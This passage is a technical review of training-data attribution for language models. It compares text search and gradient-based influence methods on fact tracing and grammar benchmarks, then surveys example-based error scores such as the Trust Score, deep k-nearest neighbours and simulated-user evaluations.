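In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a given fact. To know where a fact came from, they took facts that the model mT5 got wrong, fine-tuned it on more than 1.5 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a name blanked out, and kept the facts it then got right. For each of these facts, the task was to find the training sentences that stated it.

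They compared BM25 with the cosine of the model's hidden representations and with TracIn, which here sums the gradient cosine over several copies of the model saved during training. To save compute, they ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, including every sentence that states the fact. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1/r if the first fact-stating sentence is in position r, so a method that always ranks that sentence second scores 0.5.

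| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Hidden representations | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.49 | 1.00 |

On real facts, the search formula that ignores the model beat both methods that use it. TracIn did better, at 0.62, with gradients from before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned these facts. This suggests that its scores don't mainly reflect which sentences taught the model those facts.

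In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked at a much larger scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, uses the cosine similarity between gradients, with a correction for curvature. They measured how well each method found sentences stating the facts among 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. They also ran the tail-patch test on each top-ranked sentence and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

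| Sentences chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a hit in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 79% | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90% |
| Human-readable standard: sentences that state the fact | – | – | +0.52% |

TrackStar's sentences stated the fact less often than BM25's, but they raised the probability the model gave it by more, and by more even than sentences that do state it. The same thing happened when Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data, where TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11% and BM25's by 0.83%. They conclude that influence and factual support are different.

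The conclusion may be right, but the tail-patch test is weak evidence for it. The test favours TrackStar for the same reason it favoured DABGO, and it undervalues passages the model has already learned.

### Stating a fact without having taught it

A document can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it. The model may have learned the fact earlier. mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia sentence may have added little during fine-tuning. Many other documents may also state the fact, in which case the model would have learned it without this one. Or the model may have inferred the fact from another one. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on the fact that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and can then infer that he was born in Hawaii.

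In all these cases a low influence score is correct. But a document can also get a low score because the model learned the fact from it so well that, by the end of training, the loss on the document and its gradient are both close to zero. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. We therefore can't use gradients from the finished model to tell a document from which it learned the fact early on from one from which it learned nothing.

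The invented facts in the first table were meant to remove these complications, since no model could have known them or inferred them from other facts. Akyürek and colleagues also gave each invented entity four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and its supporting documents often used different words. Of the documents in TracIn's top ten, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% of those in BM25's. But the invented facts were both new to the model and worded differently from the real ones, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

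### Why the early results conflicted

Later work suggests that wording is a large part of the answer. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall on the real facts dropped sharply when a program paraphrased the queries. TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same blanked-out word, whether or not they stated the fact.

For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed much of the word overlap by replacing an entity in the supporting texts with a related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the texts taught a coherent false fact. The table shows the share of supporting texts that each method ranked in its top 50.

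| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation cosine | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

BM25 now did worse than the gradient cosine on every model. This supports the view that BM25's earlier lead came from shared words, but it doesn't show that gradients are needed. On the largest model, comparing representations worked as well as the gradient cosine, and the gradient dot product did worse than BM25.

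Jiao and colleagues found that a different kind of surface resemblance misled attribution methods in a second task, where the goal was to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. When the researchers added safe refusals of unsafe requests to the harmless set, every method performed much worse. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average precision of the representation cosine fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The methods mistook many refusals for unsafe conversations because the two look alike. No method was best across all the benchmark's tasks.

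These benchmarks differ in several ways at once, which makes their results hard to compare. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that changes one property of the training data at a time. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on fictitious knowledge, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether the data included distractors, documents that copy the wording of the queries but describe other functions.

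Repetition had a large effect on the results, while the number of facts had little. With one document per function, TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, found it about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, it found less than 10% of them. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a unique name that appears in both the query and the documents.

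Some of this decline could be correct, since removing one of 50 documents that teach the same thing should change very little. But Yu and colleagues recovered most of the missing documents by changing the scores in two ways, so the gradients contained the information needed to find them.

One change is to replace the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, with −log(p / (1 − p)). The gradient of the usual loss equals the gradient of this alternative multiplied by (1 − p). That factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with probability 0.99 and 0.8 for one predicted with probability 0.2, so a word that states a well-learned fact can count 80 times less than an unpredictable word elsewhere in the document. This is the same saturation as before, at the level of single words, and the alternative loss removes it.

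The other change is to average only the highest-scoring tokens, because averaging over all the tokens in a long document can hide a few informative words. The table shows the share of supporting documents that the gradient dot product recovered with 50 documents per function and distractors present.

| | Usual loss | Alternative loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

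To check that the new scores also reflect causes, Yu and colleagues returned to the real facts used by Akyürek and colleagues, removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8% using the usual loss and by 40% using the alternative loss. With EK-FAC, it fell by 30% using the usual loss and by 46% with both changes. The original scores had therefore missed documents that the model depended on.

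Together, the benchmarks suggest that BM25 does better than gradient methods when the query and the supporting document share a rare word, such as a person's name or the name of a made-up function, and worse otherwise. Gradient methods do worse when the model has learned the fact well or from many documents. A benchmark can favour either approach through design choices that have little to do with how good the explanations would be.

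### Removing a property and retraining

Most of these experiments assume that the documents stating a fact are the ones that taught it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this assumption before scoring any method. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Remove every training sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on what remains. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
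3. Compute influence scores for those queries in the full model and check whether the removed sentences come out on top.

They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four points of grammar. Each query is a pair of sentences, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

| Property | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars |
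| Question word order (wh-islands) | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself |

They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. This difference should isolate the property, since the correct and incorrect sentences are otherwise nearly the same. They compared three approximations of the influence function: GradSim (which leaves out the Hessian), TrackStar, and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC). They normalised all three to limit the effect of large gradients. The next table gives the results for the largest model in per cent. The last three columns show what share of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

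| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the filtered model lost three of the four abilities. It mostly kept the fourth, existential "there", possibly because the filter missed some sentences. The best precision in the table, 85.5%, therefore comes from only 69 of 1,000 sentence pairs.

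The reflexive pairs have a different problem. The filtered model got 354 pairs wrong that the full model had got right, but the accuracies imply that it also got 103 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and shuffled the data differently for the two, so some of the 354 pairs may have changed by chance. For those pairs, the removed sentences would not be the right ones for the scores to pick out, and low precision would not mean that the scores were bad.

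BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision and matched the best influence method on question word order, but it did worse on the other two properties. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the sentences in a reflexive pair differ by only one word. The difference between their BM25 scores therefore depends almost entirely on whether a training sentence contains "himself" or "herself", which is nearly the definition of the property.

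An ordinary user's query does not come with an incorrect version whose influence scores can be subtracted. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone, the results stayed fairly similar for existential "there", question word order and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. A system that explains free text would have to work without the subtraction, so it would probably find fewer relevant sentences than the table suggests.

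For facts, they used pairs of entities such as Warsaw and Poland and removed every sentence containing both. If one entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences containing only that entity. At most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both entities for the model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26% for the model trained on Wikipedia. These rates are still far above chance. If 500 sentences in a pool of five million contained both entities, a randomly drawn sentence would be one of them 0.01% of the time.

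With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A user who asked why the model answered "France" for Paris would mostly see sentences that mention only one of the two. But the filter also removed sentences that name only a rare entity, and these count as misses, so removed sentences ranked highly more often than the precision figures indicate.

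The retraining result for facts is more surprising than the precision, because removal lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The full model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and the filtered model got 261 of these wrong. It still answered the other 400 or so correctly, although the filter had removed every sentence it detected that named both entities.

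### How far attribution methods agree

If influence and resemblance pick out different examples, methods based on them should rank the training data differently. Schoenegger and Roth measure this directly by comparing 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 documents for each. The methods draw on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap.

They used three kinds of measure. The first compares two methods' underlying representations by checking whether both treat the same documents as similar. The second is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for a query. The third takes random pairs of documents and tests whether one method's scores can predict which document the other ranks higher.

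The rankings agreed moderately within a source and little across sources. The other two measures showed a sharper divide. Representations were similar among methods with the same source but mostly not across sources. Accuracy on the pairs was consistently above 75% only for methods with the same source. Across sources, it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and word overlap. A text search that takes little compute is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method, at least for fine-tuned models like these.

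In the pairwise test, plain gradient similarity and the influence function each predicted the other's choices well, even though they had almost no rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this agreement may explain why earlier studies found low correlations between methods that performed similarly in practice.

The two measures are closely related. If two rankings order a share a of all pairs the same way, their Kendall rank correlation is 2a − 1, so a correlation of zero means they agree on half the pairs. The pairwise test can score higher than that because it fits a weight for each query, which may be negative. Suppose two methods agree on 80% of pairs for one query and on 20% for another. The correlations are 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero, but the test reaches 80% accuracy on both queries by reversing the ranking for the second.

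A high pairwise accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the methods agree on some queries and rank documents in nearly the opposite order on others. Someone who replaced one method with the other would need to know which case applied for a given query, because otherwise the display might show documents from the wrong end of the ranking.

In 60 side-by-side comparisons, Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods placed nearest to a given document. Word overlap often matched documents with the same prompt template. The other methods grouped documents by the kind of response they contained, such as step-by-step solutions to unrelated problems. Some of these methods placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date. A user might see no connection between the two, but both train the model to say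 that it won't or can't answer.

### Poor estimates or indirect evidence

The mismatch between influence and relevance may arise because the influence estimates are poor and miss relevant examples that the model learned from. Or the estimates may be roughly right, and models learn a good deal from indirect evidence, meaning examples that neither state the fact nor contain the construction.

Several findings support the first reading. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the documents describing a made-up function were the only possible source of the answer, so the methods that missed them were wrong. In the controlled removal study, K-FAC found three times as many relevant sentences about question word order as TrackStar did for the same model and queries, a gap that indirect evidence can't explain. Some top sentences for facts also look like side effects of the formula. About 22% had no main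 verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."), and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that normalising the gradients gives too much weight to a name in a very short sentence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

The 400 facts that survived removal support the second reading, as do many of the passages that Chang and colleagues found. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different person named Alemayehu. That passage doesn't state the fact, but a model could use it to associate the name with Ethiopia. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's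 name. Other passages had no apparent connection, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac.

Passages like these show that indirect learning is plausible, but a plausible passage may still have had no effect. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained. They compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and ran the whole test on five small models.

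Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy further for every phenomenon and every model. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most word overlap lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon the sentences were chosen for. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and by 0.3 on another.

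This is the best evidence that models learn from examples that don't contain the thing learned, and that influence scores can find them. It also counts against the view that the scores are merely noisy, since noise would not pick out sentences whose removal does this much harm. Four features of the experiment limit how far it extends to explanations:

- **The rules define the phenomena narrowly.** For one rule about reflexives, a sentence counts as direct evidence only if its subject contains a relative clause. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" therefore counts as indirect, although most users would find it relevant to a query about "themselves". Overall, the influential sentences met parts of the rules at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.
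- **The comparison with direct evidence is uneven.** Removing the influential indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contain the phenomenon. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct ones at random, and the most influential of them might have mattered more.
- **The largest drops were mostly for phenomena that the models had barely learned.** Removing data there may only have shifted the models' preferences on the test's sentence templates.
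- **The scores describe a whole phenomenon.** Dai and colleagues averaged over several hundred sentence pairs and removed thousands of sentences at once. The top five sentences for a single output could be much less reliable.

For grammar, the evidence directly supports the second reading, and part of the mismatch comes from calling an example irrelevant when a user would not. For facts, the evidence is less clear. The survival of 400 facts shows that the models didn't need sentences naming both entities, but not that they used the single-entity sentences at the top of the ranking instead. Testing this would mean removing those single-entity sentences, keeping the ones that name both entities, and retraining.

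Model size may also matter. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. They suggest that better models rely more on text that states the fact. The same trend could also appear if better models have gradients that are easier to compare. Even at 8 billion parameters, BM25 found the fact-stating sentences more often than TrackStar did.

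## Measuring how well examples predict the model's errors

A user can receive relevant and faithful examples and still not know whether the model's answer is right. Testing whether examples help with this requires telling apart three tasks:

- Simulation: predict what the model will output on a new input. Accuracy on this task is the explanation's simulatability.
- Error judgement: look at an input and the model's output, and decide whether the output is wrong.
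- Error description: name the kinds of input on which the model's errors cluster.

Someone can simulate a model well without foreseeing any of its errors. Suppose a model names the right species for 90 of 100 bird photographs, and an ornithologist who recognises all 100 assumes that the model does too. The ornithologist predicts the right species every time, which matches the model's output on 90 photographs and gives a simulatability of 90%, but misses all ten errors.

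Overall accuracy is just as uninformative for error judgement. A beginner who accepts all 100 of the model's answers makes the right judgement 90 times but catches no errors. Researchers therefore need to report results on both tasks separately for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong. This split can change the conclusion. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing examples. Participants simulated a bird classifier about equally well overall with either method, but on the photographs it misclassified, they scored 46.3% with one and 40.3% with the other.

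Describing a model's errors helps developers but rarely shows whether a single prediction is wrong. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test photographs. Cats and dogs made up a fifth of the photographs and 38% of the errors, so the error rate was 13.4% for those two classes and 5.5% for the rest. A developer who knew this could collect more photographs of cats and dogs. But the network recognised 84% of the cats, so a user would learn little from these error rates about whether it had mislabelled a particular photograph of a cat.

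### AUROC, selective error rates and the confidence baseline

A program can attempt error judgement by giving each prediction an error score, where a higher score means more doubt. Take five predictions:

| Prediction | Error score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Wrong |
| B | 0.5 | Right |
| C | 0.4 | Wrong |
| D | 0.3 | Right |
| E | 0.1 | Right |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Here, the error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct prediction (all but C against B), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

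Another measure is the error rate among the predictions a system would keep if it set aside its most doubtful ones, perhaps for a person to check. The share it keeps is the coverage. With all five predictions, the error rate is 40%. Setting A aside lowers it to 25%, but setting B aside as well raises it to about 33%, because B was right. Researchers often average this error rate over all levels of coverage. The average depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score, so it is best for comparing scores for the same model.

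AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, and it can be high despite many false alarms. On Gogulapati's network, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.92. Setting aside the 1,000 least confident predictions removed 425 of the 708 errors, but it also removed 575 correct predictions.

Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts. It requires no stored examples and almost no extra computation, so an example-based score should be judged by how much it improves error prediction over confidence alone. A fair test fits one error predictor to confidence alone and another to confidence plus the example-based score, then compares them on new data.

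*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) comes close to this design for language models. It compares a classifier that uses only the probability of the generated answer with one that also uses how often the wording occurs in the training data. But the second classifier also uses the probability of the prompt, so the training data may not account for all of any difference between the two.

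### The Trust Score

The best-known error score based on stored examples comes from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It is a ratio of two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

A filter first removes a chosen fraction of each class's training examples, dropping those in the sparsest regions, judged by the distance to their ten nearest neighbours in the class. The distance to a class is then the distance to its closest remaining example.

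Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". The closest training cat is at a distance of 4, the closest fox at 2 and the closest dog at 5. The Trust Score is 2/4 = 0.5. A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would choose a different class, here "fox". If another photograph has its closest cat at 2 and the closest image of any other class at 6, the score is 6/2 = 3.

The filter matters because a single bad example can determine either distance. If the training set contained a fox mislabelled "cat" at a distance of 1 from the first photograph, the unfiltered score would be 2/1 = 2, and a doubtful prediction would look reliable.

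A display could show the two training photographs that determine the score, the closest cat and the closest fox. They would serve as a supporting and a contrasting example, and the user could check whether the query looks more like the fox than the cat.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a sufficiently low score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently high one means that it agrees. This is weaker than a guarantee about errors, because even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If 30% of the animals with a certain appearance are foxes and the rest are cats, it will answer "cat" for all of them and be wrong 30% of the time.

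In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on five small tabular datasets, the Trust Score identified both correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the model's confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On handwritten digits, this advantage shrank as a network was trained for longer and its accuracy rose. On larger image datasets there was little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call their result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, essentially negative.

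Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with their own networks in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. They also trained a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which is unknown when the system is in use. The table shows AUROC, averaged over five runs.

| Data and network | Confidence | Trust Score | Second network |
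|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.872 |

The Trust Score matched confidence on digits but did worse on the harder photographs. On CIFAR-10, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 1.8% with the Trust Score and 1.3% with confidence. The second network, which retrieves no examples, did best throughout.

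Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful in high dimensions. For independent, normally distributed features of equal spread, the distances between random pairs of points typically vary by about 25% around their mean when there are 8 features, but by only about 3% when there are 512. The ratio of the distances to the nearest cat and the nearest fox is then close to 1, and small chance differences determine whether it is above or below 1.

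This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues reduced the representations to 20 dimensions for their larger image datasets and still saw little benefit. Another possible reason is that a well-trained network uses most of the information in its last hidden layer to compute its output, so distances in that layer would add little information beyond the model's confidence. This would also fit the shrinking advantage on digits.

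### Combining neighbours with confidence

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, train a small network to combine the two sources. For each class, their method finds the K nearest training examples and converts each distance d into a similarity, e⁻ᵈ. With three classes and K = 3, this gives nine similarities. The small network takes these and the classifier's three output probabilities, and produces a score for each class. It learns from a validation set, which is labelled data that the classifier did not train on. The next table gives the AUROC on three tabular datasets.

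| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Satellite data | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Credit card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
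| | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

The Trust Score beats confidence in three of the nine rows, two of them for logistic regression. This can be explained by treating the score as a second prediction from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which helps when that classifier is right and the model is wrong. Logistic regression can only separate classes with straight boundaries, so it probably misclassifies many letters that a nearest-neighbour classifier would recognise. On credit card defaults, the neighbours' labels are weak evidence of the query's label, so the second prediction is poor whichever model is being checked.

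The combination is the best of the three everywhere. Part of its advantage could come from the extra labelled data, but Xiong and colleagues also trained versions on the neighbours alone and on the output probabilities alone. The combination beat both on all seven tabular datasets in that comparison, so the neighbours did contribute to the advantage. However, a user can no longer work out the score from the examples, because it depends on learned weights and on neighbours from every class.

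On CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues report a higher AUROC for the Trust Score (0.870) than for confidence (0.837), while Corbière and colleagues report a lower one (0.879 against 0.912). The Trust Score's AUROC is nearly the same in both studies, but the AUROC for confidence differs by more than seven points, so whether the Trust Score did better depended mostly on how good the network's confidence was. A paper that reports an advantage for neighbours should therefore show that its confidence baseline is as good as those other researchers have obtained on the same data.

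### Label agreement and reconstruction

The Trust Score uses one layer and, in its simplest form, one example from each of two classes. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses every layer. At each layer, it finds the 75 training examples closest to the query and counts those with a label other than the candidate. The sum of these counts over all layers measures how poorly the training data support the candidate label.

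They convert this count into a credibility by comparing it with the counts for held-out examples under their true labels. Suppose a network has four layers, giving 300 neighbours, and 12 of them are not cats. If 60 of 750 held-out examples have a count of 12 or more, the credibility of "cat" is 60/750, or 0.08. The system outputs the label with the highest credibility, so it replaces the network's output layer, as a wrapper box does. This hardly changed accuracy on the three image datasets they tested.

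A credibility of 0.08 means that few held-out examples had so little support, not that the answer has an 8% chance of being right. Up to about 10% of ordinary inputs can have a credibility below 0.1. If the share is near that limit and the classifier is wrong on only 1% of inputs, most low-credibility predictions are correct.

The evidence for credibility is better on unfamiliar inputs, such as distorted images and images from classes the network never trained on. Average credibility on these inputs was below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. Detecting an input from an unknown class is a special case of error prediction, because every answer the network can give is wrong. Success in this case doesn't show that credibility would separate misclassified images of cats from correctly classified ones.

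*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimplEx, which approximates a query's hidden representation by a weighted average of the representations of stored examples. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The distance between the query's representation and the closest such average, called the corpus residual, measures how much of the query the examples fail to account for.

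| Query | Best average | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 75% cats, 25% fox | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 50% cats, 50% fox | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 50% cats, 50% fox | 2.8 |

A large residual means that these examples cannot explain the query, which is what Crabbé and colleagues use it to detect. As an error score, however, it can miss queries that the model is likely to get wrong. The query at (2, 1) has a residual of zero, even though it lies halfway between cats and foxes, where a classifier is likely to make mistakes. The mixture of labels in the average would be a better warning there. The residual also depends on the stored examples, which need not come from the training set, so a poor choice of examples can produce a large residual for a query that the model handles well.

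### Where neighbour scores stand against confidence

Recent results mostly favour confidence for predicting errors on ordinary inputs. Gogulapati compared confidence with the distance from the query's representation to the centre of its predicted class, then used logistic regression to combine these signals, along with entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.

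| Error score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 8,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mostly among the most trusted predictions, where the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. The effect almost disappeared when the system kept 90% of its predictions. AUROC alone does not show where in the ranking the errors increased.

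A combination that ignored distance would have done no worse than confidence and entropy, so the worse result must be partly due to how Gogulapati fitted the combination. Logistic regression optimizes the accuracy of probabilities, not the ranking, and there were only 76 errors to fit it on. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that noise in the distances changed the ranking of the many predictions with almost identical confidence. Xiong and colleagues got a better result with a more flexible combination that used individual neighbours instead of class centres.

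The weaker ranking mattered more when labelled data were scarce. Gogulapati looked for cut-offs that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among the predictions kept. With 250 labelled images, the system could keep 71% of the test images when ranking by confidence, but no cut-off met the guarantee when ranking by distance or by the three-signal combination. With 1,000 labelled images, it could keep 85% using confidence, 62% using distance and 81% using the combination.

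These results come from one training run, and distance to a class centre is a cruder measure than the Trust Score. But the conclusion agrees with the wider literature. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate alternatives rarely beat simple confidence scores at detecting failures, and scores based on representations are designed more to detect unfamiliar inputs than misclassified ordinary ones. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) also flags unreliable predictions by their distance from class centres, but it measures distance between vectors of output probabilities and describes this distance as a proxy for confidence.

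Language models leave more room for improvement because their confidence can be a poor guide to their errors. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,999 pairs of science questions and answers. The probability that the model gave to an answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.578. A score measuring how far the hidden representation points in a direction estimated from 50 examples reached 0.693. This suggests that hidden representations contain signs of error that the output probability doesn't reflect. The score retrieves no neighbours, however, so the result isn't evidence that a neighbour search would find those signs.

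Similarity between texts can even mislead. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.38 for the similarity between a response and its source text. A value below 0.5 means the score ranks cases in the wrong direction, and reversing it would give 0.62, although the paper calls the result near-random. The paper attributes the result to invented responses reusing the source's vocabulary. A fitted combination that included this similarity reached 0.960, less than a plain average of two other detectors.

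These language-model scores do not test training examples directly. The Trust Score and label counts are hard to apply to language models, because a training passage usually has no class label to compare with a free-text answer. A closer equivalent would be to retrieve passages on the same subject, check whether they state the same answer, and measure how much this improves error prediction over using the answer's probability alone.

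### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train or prompt a second model to stand in for the user. They give this model the explanations and use its accuracy on a task to measure how valuable the explanations are. Most of these tests use simulation, so they have the same weakness as the ornithologist example unless researchers split the results.

Rong and colleagues use a simulated user both to choose examples and to evaluate them. Their procedure, I-CEE, works as follows:

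1. Find a small set of concepts in the classifier's hidden representation, such as colours or shapes, from which its final layers can reproduce its predictions.
2. Model the user as a copy of the classifier with an adjustable weight on each concept. Fit the weights to labels that the user has given.
3. Choose training images whose explanations most reduce the user model's confidence in the classifier's label. The idea comes from research on learning, which finds that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about.
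4. Retrain the user model on the chosen images with the classifier's labels, and count how often it then predicts the classifier's output on test images.

The explanations also include a heat map of each image, so the test does not isolate the effect of the examples. For the bird photographs, the simulated user could initially distinguish only two groups among four similar species. I-CEE gave the best results on these photographs once it showed at least 20% of the training images (24 photographs). On CIFAR-100, two standard methods for choosing informative examples did better than I-CEE.

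With a simulated user, researchers can control what the user knows at the start. In a test with coloured shapes, Rong and colleagues created one user who relied on colour and another who relied on shape. Simulatability was high only when the examples had been chosen for the user who saw them. Finding and matching real people with such clean differences would be hard.

But this user model can copy the classifier unusually well because it contains the classifier's own layers. If all its concept weights were 1, it would make much the same predictions, including the same mistakes. A person who studied the same 24 photographs would not acquire those layers. The test is also somewhat circular, since I-CEE selects examples using the same kind of user model that is later used to measure their value. The advantage on birds did not carry over to people's overall accuracy.

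A newer approach uses a language model as the simulated user. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a smaller model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the smaller model's answer to a second. They compared predictions made with and without an explanation of the first answer, on 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

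| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

None of these explanations consists of training examples, but the experiment includes a control that studies of example-based explanations should also use. Hong and Roth gave the simulated user Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the user predicted Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task, which would help in predicting any competent model. The equivalent control for example-based explanations would show the user examples retrieved for a different model.

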